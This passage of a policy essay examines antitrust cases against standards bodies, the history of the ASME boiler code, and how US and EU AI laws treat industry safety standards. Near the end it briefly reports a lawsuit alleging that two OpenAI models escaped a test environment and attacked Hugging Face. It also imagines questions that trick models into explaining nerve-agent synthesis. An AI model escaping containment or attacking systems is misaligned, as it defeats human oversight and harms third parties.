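The lower courts dismissed the suit because Radiant had not alleged harm to the public. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a conspiracy to refuse gas was by its nature a restraint that the Sherman Act forbids, however small the victim. The Court decided only whether the suit could continue, and Radiant had not yet proved any of its allegations.

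The refusal of gas mattered more to the decision than the refusal of the seal. The Court later observed, in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), that competitors who act together to enforce a private standard face stricter scrutiny than those who merely agree on one. This creates a problem for anyone who wants an AI standards body to have real penalties. If its members included companies that rent out computing power, they could punish a developer by refusing to serve it. That would probably work, but it would closely resemble the refusal to supply gas.

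### A safety letter about boilers

A boiler can explode if its water runs low, so the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) required a device that cuts off the fuel when the level gets too low. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. M&M's device used a float that fell with the water. In the mid-1960s a new competitor, Hydrolevel, introduced a fixed probe. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, and can briefly drop below a probe when nothing is wrong, so Hydrolevel added a short delay before the cutoff. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an important customer, switched from M&M to Hydrolevel.

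An M&M vice president, John James, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes how he and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurance company. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. M&M sent the letter in another executive's name. ASME's staff forwarded it to Hardin, who wrote the reply. He treated the reply as "unofficial", which meant he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery.

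Hardin warned in his reply that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. But if the water could fall an inch during the delay, the installer could mount the probe an inch higher. M&M's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code.

When Hydrolevel complained in 1972, ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of Hardin's letter and added a warning suggested by James, who by then chaired the subcommittee. Customers remained wary. After a 1974 Wall Street Journal article prompted it to investigate, ASME concluded that its officials had acted properly. It never discovered that James had helped write the original question. His role became public only in 1975, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within months, but before the trial it had to sell all its assets except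 the lawsuit.

M&M settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000. ASME went to trial, lost, and was ordered to pay about $7.5 million. An appeals court found the damages excessive, and the parties settled for $4.75 million after a retrial on the amount.

The Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. It held that a standards body is responsible for agents who act with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders have good reason to think they speak for it. The body is responsible even if it never approved of their actions and gained nothing from them. The Court reasoned that only ASME could supervise all its volunteers, and that excusing it whenever it was unaware of their conduct would discourage it from monitoring them.

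Justice Powell, dissenting, pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. He feared that it might stop answering them to protect itself. Instead, ASME began publishing its interpretations so that other engineers could spot errors. It found a few interpretations that needed technical corrections.

The Court also quoted an M&M executive who recommended in November 1973 that the company keep James on. The executive praised his talent for getting the committees that write codes to "legislate" for M&M's benefit, called this a planned strategy, and cited the company's market share of more than 70 per cent as evidence that it worked. The executive may have exaggerated James's achievements to protect his job, and good products may also have contributed to M&M's market share. But companies rarely state in writing that they send people to committees to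 get codes written for their benefit.

### The steel makers' 230 recruits

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments adopt the code with little or no change. It covers conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. Nearly all conduit was steel in 1980, when Indian Head began selling a plastic version that it said was cheaper to install. Indian Head asked the association to allow plastic conduit in the 1981 code. A professional panel approved the proposal, which then needed votes from a simple majority of the members at the association's annual meeting.

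Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, met with other steel companies and its sales agents to plan how to stop plastic conduit. According to the Supreme Court, they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied alone recruited 155, including the wife of a sales director. The companies paid more than $100,000 for the recruits' memberships and expenses, or about $435 each. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke.

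The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other members favoured plastic conduit by 390 to 164. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which refused to change the result because the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them.

Open membership, which people who worry about closed consortia often recommend, gave the steel makers in this case a way around a panel that had already decided against them. To prevent this, the association would have needed a limit on each industry's representation at the annual meeting, or a rule against last-minute members. Limiting each industry's seats on the drafting committee would not have prevented it.

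The steel companies may still have been partly sincere. The fear that burning plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise building had some scientific basis, and the jury found that Allied acted at least partly on a genuine belief that the product was unsafe, which made it both a bootlegger and a Baptist in Yandle's terms. The association later approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in the 1984 code and for all buildings in the 1987 code, so the vote had given steel at least three more years of protection.

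The jury decided that Allied had unreasonably restrained trade and set Indian Head's losses at $3.8 million, which the law would triple to $11.4 million.

### Why the protection for lobbying did not apply

Allied argued that it had been lobbying. American law gives companies wide freedom to ask the government for rules that hurt their competitors. This is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases of 1961 and 1965. In the first, railways had run a publicity campaign for stricter laws on trucks, including weight limits. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply, even though the railways wanted to damage a competitor and used deceptive methods.

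The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, filed when Allied's case was before the appeals court, gives two reasons for the doctrine: Congress wrote the Sherman Act to regulate business, not politics, and the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. The doctrine does not cover a "sham", in which a company asks for government action it has no real interest in getting.

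Allied's argument had some merit, because governments adopted the code so routinely that the best way to influence the law on conduit was to influence the code. The trial judge agreed, called the association "akin to a legislature" and set aside the jury's verdict. The appeals court disagreed, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against Allied by seven votes to two.

Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, accepted that Allied genuinely wanted to influence governments. But if that were enough, he wrote, competitors could fix a price and claim immunity because they also hoped a regulator would adopt it. No government had given the association official authority, and many of the voters had money at stake. The law allows competitors to write standards together only on the understanding that they will be nonpartisan. Allied had also gone beyond persuasion by organising enough votes to decide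 the outcome itself.

The ruling left companies considerable freedom. Allied could still present accurate evidence to the association and could lobby states and cities directly with full immunity. Brennan admitted that the case was "close to the line". The damages covered only the harm the code did through its own influence on buyers. Indian Head received nothing for sales it lost because governments wrote the code into law, which Allied itself said caused most of the harm.

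Justice White, dissenting, thought the case for immunity was even stronger than it had been for the railways. He objected that the association and everyone who helped write its codes would now face antitrust suits if their work restricted competition and failed to satisfy a court.

### The 2004 act

Hydrolevel's victory meant that a non-profit standards body could owe triple damages because of one dishonest volunteer. Congress reduced this risk in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Under the Act, courts judge the standards work of open and balanced bodies by its effects, under the "rule of reason", rather than treating it as illegal per se. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of its work is liable only for actual damages, and a court can make a plaintiff who brings a frivolous suit against it pay the body's legal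 costs.

The act does not give the same protection to the companies that take part. Suppose steel makers packed a meeting today and caused the same $3.8 million loss. They could still owe $11.4 million, while an association that had notified the government would owe no more than $3.8 million, if it was liable at all. (Indian Head originally sued the National Fire Protection Association too, but dropped the claim before the trial.)

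The act also excludes conduct such as exchanging price information or dividing up a market. A consortium that admits only firms meeting its own criteria would struggle to show that it is open and balanced enough to qualify. The act therefore does little for AI developers who worry about their own liability when they meet.

### How typical these cases are

The code that excluded plastic conduit was one of 32,000 standards from more than 420 private organisations, according to the Justice Department and FTC brief. The three Supreme Court cases are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of these organisations' work, because lawsuits make abuse look more common than it is. Firms sue when they believe someone has cheated them, and they are more likely to continue if they find good evidence. A committee that rejects a dangerous product after an honest discussion is unlikely to produce a famous case.

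Some abuse never reaches a court. Hydrolevel learned of Hardin's letter from a former customer months after he wrote it, and ASME investigated but did not find out who was behind it. If James had not testified to the Senate, there might have been no case. A firm nearly ruined by a standard may also be unable to pay for years of litigation, and a would-be competitor that gives up before selling anything has few lost profits to claim.

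The government itself had also acted against standards bodies. Its brief cites a 1972 settlement with ASME, a year after Hardin's letter, and a 1985 settlement with the American Society of Sanitary Engineering. But we can't calculate from court records how often committees exclude rivals unfairly.

### Who gets their way in committees

Economists have also studied ordinary committee work, where there may be no wrongdoing. *Technological Choice in Voluntary Standards Committees*, a 1990 article by Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu, examined how committees chose between competing technologies. Committees were more likely to choose a technology if larger firms supported it and if its supporters submitted more written contributions. Large firms can afford to send more engineers and write more papers, so they may have an advantage even under rules that treat everyone equally. But they may also support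 better technologies, or ones that more customers already use.

Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards and lets anyone take part. Its committees took longer to agree as the internet became commercial between 1993 and 2003. To find out why, Simcoe compared proposed standards with documents that the task force published only for information, which gave companies less to fight over. He linked the slowdown in standards to conflicts between participants with commercial interests in different designs.

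This is evidence that commercial interests affect committees, but not that large firms usually win. A slow committee may frustrate all of them. Still, delay tends to help firms that already sell a product, as it helped the makers of steel conduit, and a start-up is less able to wait.

Simcoe and David Waguespack found that name recognition gives a subtler advantage in *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011). When the same task force received unusually many proposals, its announcement emails replaced some authors' names with "et al.", hiding both well-known and obscure names more or less by accident. They estimated that name recognition could explain up to three-quarters of the difference in publication between proposals from high-status and low-status authors. The effect disappeared for proposals that had already passed an initial screening and received closer attention. Newcomers can evidently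 lose out because busy people read proposals from familiar names first, even when no one is conspiring to exclude them.

The available figures on AI standards committees mostly show who attends. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write standards that support the European Union's AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 committee members in its January 2025 report *Bias Baked In*. It found that 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society.

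These figures are a reason to worry that consumers have too little influence, but they don't show that JTC 21 excludes competitors. The companies compete with each other, and some would suffer if a standard favoured the largest developers. National standards bodies, not individual experts, cast the formal votes. The number of experts may better indicate who writes the drafts, which matters if Weiss and Sirbu's finding about written contributions also holds for AI. Better evidence would be a record of whose amendments the committee accepted and how much the resulting standards cost firms of different sizes.

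### The request for an exemption for AI

In 2026 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said at an event in Washington in mid-September, as quoted by Mondaq, which publishes law firms' analyses. In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. Aidan Gomez had expressed a similar suspicion when he called the large developers a cartel.

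Other current and former officials said the companies didn't need an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, wrote that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books" and that those laws could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, invited the developers to bring him their concerns and promised a meeting. His department was also reportedly considering new guidance.

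Woodward alluded to an April 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity from the Justice Department and the FTC. In it, the agencies told companies that they were unlikely to get into antitrust trouble for sharing technical information about threats, such as the signature of a piece of malware or a way to block it. This information differs from the prices, costs and production plans that competitors might use to form a cartel.

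An AI developer could share similar information. Suppose it discovers a series of questions that tricks its model into explaining how to make a nerve agent. It warns its competitors, who find that the same questions work on their models, and each company fixes the problem in its own way. The companies have shared useful information without agreeing on prices, products or release dates.

An agreement on release dates is much harder to defend. Suppose each of two developers could release its next model a month early by spending an extra $200 million. If only one does so, it takes $300 million in profit from the other. If both do, these gains cancel out and each has wasted $200 million. An agreement to wait would save each company $200 million, even if neither used the extra month to make its model safer, and customers would get both models a month later. We therefore can't infer from the companies'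 support for such an agreement that it would reduce any danger.

But the extra month might prevent a disaster if the developers used it for testing that neither could otherwise risk waiting for. Antitrust law has difficulty considering this benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the rule of reason concerns how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is desirable. Developers who agreed to slow down because competition made them careless would have a similar problem. The officials have good grounds for saying that existing law lets companies exchange threat reports, but the companies have reason to doubt that it lets them slow down together.

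Shared safety tests fall between the two. The Supreme Court observed in Allied's case that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make, distribute or buy certain products. A court would probably ask whether the test measures a real danger, whether outsiders can take it on fair terms, and whether each company still decides for itself about release. Mondaq advises companies to define their cooperation narrowly, keep their decisions independent and consider who might be excluded.

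The developers can still ask Congress for a law that slows everyone down. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine would protect them even if they hoped the law would hurt smaller competitors. It would probably not protect a joint pause intended to show Congress that such a law was needed. Brennan considered a similar case, in which firms restrict output to dramatise their industry's plight and encourage legislation, and did not think they should be immune.

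### Guidance or exemption

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have several ways to work together on safety, which vary in protection and oversight. One established procedure is a business review, in which companies describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue them. This suits a plan to exchange threat reports, because the companies can specify in advance what they will share.

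State governments and private companies can still sue despite federal guidance and reviews, and courts may find the federal government's opinion persuasive but are not bound by it. The cybersecurity precedent also helps the developers more than the officials' remarks suggest. In 2015, a year after the policy statement, Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threat information between companies from antitrust law, while leaving price-fixing illegal. A similar exemption for AI could cover information about attacks, vulnerabilities and dangerous model behaviour without covering release dates.

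In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". But they propose a structure for safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

The breadth of any exemption matters because excluded firms also use private suits to defend themselves. Hydrolevel sued after ASME had cleared its own officials, and Indian Head sued after the fire association's board had let the vote stand. A start-up that failed an unfair AI safety test could be in the same position, and a broad exemption might leave it able to appeal only to the body that wrote the test.

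## Whether voluntary standards become law

A start-up that fails an unfair test can ignore the result unless a customer, an insurer or a government requires it to pass. American states have required compliance with the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for about a century, which is why a letter interpreting that code could frighten Hydrolevel's customers. Some boiler makers lobbied for the laws that made the code compulsory, and others opposed those laws.

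### Exploding boilers and failed bills

In 1880, the year engineers founded ASME, 159 boilers exploded in the United States. More than 2,000 exploded in the society's first decade, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so in an average year at least one in 500 exploded. Owners also ran boilers at higher pressures, typically 80 pounds per square inch in 1890, up from 30 in 1850.

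The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company developed an early standard in 1888, and the new American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted it a year later, according to Brennan's history of the state inspectors' organisation, *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*.

The association's committees also campaigned for uniform inspection laws in various states between 1890 and 1896 and failed every time, according to an old article in the online archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes. Legislators thought any inspection law would be a hardship for manufacturers, presumably including the factory owners who used boilers. Under Stigler's theory, we would expect an organised group of producers to have more success, but these producers' customers were also businesses with political influence.

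### Brockton and the first state rules

More than 400 people worked at R. B. Grover's shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. In March 1905 the factory shut down its newer boiler for maintenance after the winter and went back to an old one, according to the New England Historical Society. The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) describes how the boiler exploded at 7:50 a.m. on 20 March and tore through the four-storey building, whose floors collapsed on top of each other. Burning coals started fires, and gas from broken pipes fed them. ASME's *Engineering History* reports 58 dead and 117 injured.

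After a boiler exploded at another shoe factory, in Lynn in 1906, the governor demanded action in an inaugural address, according to ASME. A five-man Board of Boiler Rules published its rules for Massachusetts in 1908. The rules limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and set requirements for rivets and safety plugs. ASME's histories differ on whether the state or the society assembled the board. Either way, Massachusetts had compulsory rules several years before ASME had a construction code.

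Ohio followed in 1911, then Michigan, and other states wrote their own codes. A boiler that met one state's rules might be illegal in the next, which made compliance difficult and expensive for manufacturers, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Century Jurisdiction*. One industry lobbyist, C. E. Gorton, claimed to have seen a boiler with 22 official stamps on it.

### Writing the code

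Edward Meier, who proposed a national code in 1911, was president of both ASME and a boiler company, and was active in the manufacturers' association. ASME formed a committee that year. Brennan lists eight members: John Stevens as chairman, plus an insurance engineer, two professors, a mechanical engineer, an iron and steel producer and two boiler manufacturers. If the boiler and steel producers count as one interest, their three places were slightly more than the third that ANSI now customarily allows one interest on a safety standard.

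Some company officials and engineers called the draft too complicated or too much like regulation, and some boiler makers opposed its limits on steam pressure. Several railway managers wanted inspection requirements different from those for stationary boilers.

John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer involved in boiler manufacturing, wrote to ASME in 1914 to protest its support for state control of boiler design. He also accused the society of underhanded dealings and of trying to sabotage his company and others. ASME's summary of the letter gives no details of the alleged sabotage, so the charge is hard to judge. But Parker had reason to worry about a committee that included two boiler manufacturers, especially if states would enforce its decisions.

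ASME published the code, dated 1914, in 1915. It covered the construction of stationary boilers and the pressures at which owners could run them.

### The American Uniform Boiler Law Society

The code still had no legal force. The American Uniform Boiler Law Society, an industry group that Gorton chaired, lobbied states to adopt it. Separate organisations therefore did the technical work and the lobbying, as they do in the nuclear industry, although some of the same companies had an interest in both.

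The American Petroleum Institute resisted a law based on its own safety standard for years because offshore drillers could hope for no rule at all. Boiler makers asked for such a law because they already faced different rules in different states. Suppose each state's rules cost a manufacturer $2,000 a year in extra drawings, tests and stamps. A company that sells in 20 states pays $40,000, and a uniform code cuts this to $2,000. A company that sells only in its home state pays $2,000 either way, but the uniform code makes it easier for manufacturers in other states to compete for its customers.

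The code could therefore hurt small local firms by removing a barrier to trade rather than by excluding them. When California considered adopting it, the only objection the state recorded came from western boiler makers who feared that eastern ones would dominate the market. California's largest manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, at 30 per cent lower cost. Those years probably overlapped with the First World War, when demand was high, so the code may not have caused all of the increase. Wartime demand doesn't explain the lower cost, but longer production runs might. The figures also cover only one successful company, so they leave out any smaller firms that closed.

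### From code to law

California's Order 820 incorporated the 1914 edition of the code, "as copyrighted in 1915", by reference into the state's safety orders, with changes that applied only to existing installations. Wisconsin's boiler orders took effect in July 1916. Eventually most American states and Canadian provinces put the code into law.

State inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors in 1919 so that a boiler approved in one state would be acceptable in others. One of its founders, C. O. Myers, approvingly called the states acting together through the board "the enforcement body of the ASME Boiler Code Committee". By his description, public officials were enforcing the decisions of a private committee. By 1924 the board had authorised 75 manufacturers, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp.

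A state that adopts one edition of a code has to act again when the code changes. The Wisconsin Industrial Commission adopted a revised code in October 1927 and did not revise it until 1944, although manufacturers began making welded boiler drums and examining the welds with X-rays in the 1930s. A state can avoid this delay by adopting future editions automatically, but that gives the private committee more power. The Maine Legislature's 1957 bill, *An Act Revising Laws Relating to Boilers and Unfired Steam Pressure Vessels*, took a middle course. It required a state board to write rules that followed ASME's code, including approved amendments and interpretations, "as nearly as practicable". The board kept some discretion, but an ASME interpretation could still influence what was legal in Maine.

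ASME credits the code with contributing significantly to public safety. This is probably true, but the number of explosions in the 1880s isn't proof. Steel had begun to replace wrought iron in boilers before 1900, insurers were already inspecting boilers, and Massachusetts and Ohio had rules of their own. Comparing explosion rates in states that adopted the code early and late would give better evidence. A code for new boilers would not have been enough to prevent the Brockton disaster, because the boiler that exploded was an old one. Existing boilers also needed inspections and pressure limits, enforced by someone with the power to shut a boiler down. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' *Recommended Boiler and Pressure Vessel Safety Legislation* argues that guidelines "do little to protect the public unless they are mandated by law". Inspectors have an interest in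 such laws because they enforce them.

### How federal agencies adopt private standards

The White House budget office had encouraged federal agencies to use private standards since the early 1980s through its Circular A-119. Congress made that policy law in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995.

The act does not itself turn any standard into law. An agency that wants to make one compulsory must normally propose a regulation, take public comments and name the document in the final rule. The agency can name only a particular edition, so the standards body cannot change federal law by publishing a new one. This protects the public from a committee that weakens its standard, but it leaves old editions in force, as happened with the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 75.

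A closed group of AI developers would not qualify for the federal preference, because it would not be open and balanced. The act applies only to federal agencies. State legislatures can refer to any document they like, and the state laws on frontier AI do not require standards bodies to be open or balanced.

### Laws that people have to buy

California's boiler order raised the still-disputed problem of a standard that is both law and a private organisation's copyrighted property. A full set of the current boiler code costs thousands of dollars. Federal law allows an agency to incorporate a document into its rules without printing it if the document is "reasonably available" to the people it affects. The Office of the Federal Register keeps copies for inspection, but this is little help to a small manufacturer far from Washington.

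Carl Malamud's non-profit, Public.Resource.Org, bought standards that had become law and posted them online for free. ASTM, the National Fire Protection Association and a society of heating and cooling engineers sued it in 2013. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that posting such standards for non-commercial purposes was fair use under copyright law. The European Court of Justice reached a similar result on different legal grounds in 2024, when it ordered the European Commission to give Malamud's organisation access to four standards on toy safety because they formed part of EU law.

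Standards bodies reply that sales pay for their staff and committees. They have backed a bill in Congress, the Pro Codes Act, that would preserve their copyright if they let people read incorporated standards online for free. A body that loses its sales income may have to rely more on dues from the companies whose products it writes standards for, which could increase industry control. But after Malamud had posted standards online for free for years, the organisations that sued him could not quantify their losses. An AI consortium whose members already cover all its costs would have an even weaker reason to charge for a document that had become law.

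### What AI laws require developers to do with standards

A law can require companies to follow an industry standard, as California's did with the boiler code. It can also accept compliance with the standard as evidence of compliance with the law, or only require companies to describe how they use such standards. The main laws on frontier AI in the United States and Europe mostly avoid making industry standards mandatory.

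| Law | What developers must do about outside standards | What they gain by following one | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Describe their approach to incorporating them | Nothing automatic | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Describe in detail how they handle incorporating them | Nothing automatic | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
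| Illinois's SB 315 | Describe their approach, and hire an auditor who follows accepted auditing standards | Nothing automatic | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act: harmonised standards | Nothing, if they can show compliance another way | A presumption of compliance | For general-purpose models, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act: code of practice | Nothing, if they can show compliance another way | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | The same |

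#### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The hypothetical start-up with $100 million in revenue, which $50 million in testing costs would have ruined, would be exempt from most of these duties.

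The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not require the developer to adopt any of these standards or practices. The summary from the Governor of California (2025) is slightly misleading on this point because it refers to how the company "has incorporated" them.

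A developer can turn an industry practice into a legal duty for itself by promising in its framework to follow it. Suppose one developer's framework promises to run a consortium's biological weapons test before every release, while another's says only that the company monitors emerging standards and considers them where appropriate. Both describe an approach, but the second developer has promised almost nothing that it could break. If the first skips the test, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The law therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague.

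A developer that regrets a promise can also change it without anyone's permission, though it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The promise is binding only until the developer changes it, which is a much weaker constraint than the boiler code placed on a manufacturer that disliked its pressure limits.

SB 53 doesn't define "industry-consensus best practices" either. It doesn't require the consensus to include users, independent experts or small companies, or even require the document to be public. The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports are obvious candidates, as would be anything SAFA published. If a few large developers agreed on a lenient test, each could cite it in its framework as an industry-consensus practice, and the attorney general would have no clear ground under the law to object.

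The legislature nevertheless made one of the developers' own voluntary practices compulsory by requiring every large developer to have a safety framework. It found that the major developers had already established such frameworks as an industry best practice, but that their reporting was inconsistent and sometimes insufficient. As with boilers, companies had shown that the practice was feasible before legislators imposed it, although the boiler code also specified how strong a boiler had to be.

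#### How SB 53 works in practice

Ziosi (2026) defends this light approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions because they have much of the expertise, but it requires them to disclose evidence and allows public bodies to check their claims. The evidence can then inform stricter rules.

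According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover, and how to sort incident reports, and it needs a stronger system for evaluating models. These are large gaps in a system that depends on verification. Expertise is also scarce. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives the incident reports.

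The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This seems right, because SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire any.

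#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the Assembly's version of the final amendment, it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The developer in the example, which only monitors emerging standards, might fail this test. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) and consider further reporting requirements. The office could probably demand a fuller explanation of why a developer rejected a standard, but it is less clear that it could order the developer to adopt one.

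Illinois copied California's wording on standards and added an audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the only one of the three state laws to require an independent audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, which addresses a weakness that Brundage and colleagues found in even the best existing assessments.

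The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which makes outside standards binding without naming them. NetChoice, a technology trade association, told legislators that this was "an impossible compliance burden" because nobody had written such standards for frontier AI, according to the website anintent. NetChoice was lobbying against the bill, but the standards are indeed missing, and whoever writes them will have considerable influence over what an audit involves. The phrase comes from financial auditing, where the accounting profession wrote the standards itself. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public oversight board in 2002 to set them for audits of listed companies.

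Under the Illinois law, even a good auditor mainly checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements and followed its own framework. If the framework adopts a weak industry test and the developer runs that test faithfully, the auditor can find full compliance.

#### A route through federal guidance

All three states also allow a developer to satisfy certain duties by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. In California and New York, this option covers only reporting serious incidents. In Illinois, it can cover the whole act if the federal document has equivalent rules on incidents and requires independent audits. A developer that chooses this option but doesn't meet the federal document's requirements violates the state law.

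An industry standard could gain legal force this way. Suppose a consortium wrote rules for incident reports and audits, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, adopted them as guidance. If Illinois then designated that guidance as equivalent to its own requirements, developers could comply with the state's law by following rules they had helped write. The conditions on equivalence would limit how weak those rules could be. No such guidance exists yet. The bills in Congress that would require audits or incident reports had not become law by late November 2026, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

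### Industry practice as a defence

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because two of its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta alleged a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both legal grounds are much older than SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

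A company accused of failing to take reasonable care may be able to cite industry practice in its defence. In discussing a California law on chatbots, Lawfare argued that judges would be reluctant to demand more than most companies do, especially if stricter measures cost more or made the product worse. Companies that expect this have less incentive to exceed the common minimum. An industry standard could strengthen the defence by putting that minimum in writing.

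Following a voluntary standard would not be a complete defence. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer that followed a lenient standard could lose for the same reason, particularly if the plaintiff had evidence that the developer knew of a better test.

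California has also begun to give audits a role in such cases, through two laws on AI auditors that Newsom signed in September 2026. The laws do not require developers to be audited, but an audit can reduce their liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors who register with the state must submit procedures that refer to applicable standards, including those of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote one of the laws, wants AI companies such as Anthropic and Google to help create standards committees.

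Two months later, Newsom's expert group instead recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). That would bring AI law closer to the Massachusetts boiler rules of 1908. Wiblin noted in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that these were still only recommendations in early December, with the legislature due to return on the 7th.

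### Harmonised standards and the European code of practice

The European Union gives standards a more definite legal effect. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission asks European standards bodies to write a standard for a legal requirement. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and it becomes a harmonised standard. Regulators then presume that a company following it meets the requirement. The standard is voluntary, but companies often find it hard to refuse because they would have to show that their own method is good enough, which may be expensive for a small firm.

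This makes it important who sits on the committee. Most of the experts on JTC 21 come from companies and consultancies, and it is writing standards mainly for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The Commission has some protection against a weak standard because it can refuse to publish the reference, and it can write its own specifications if the standards bodies don't produce an adequate one.

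No harmonised standard was ready when the duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, so the EU used a code of practice instead. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but signing it doesn't give them the full presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

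The EU act's penalties give developers a stronger reason to take these documents seriously than the American laws do. A developer with $20 billion in worldwide revenue could be fined up to $600 million under the act, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commission could begin imposing such fines in August 2026 under the act's timetable.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum, signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta must still obey the act and convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

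## Whether members of self-regulating bodies behave more safely

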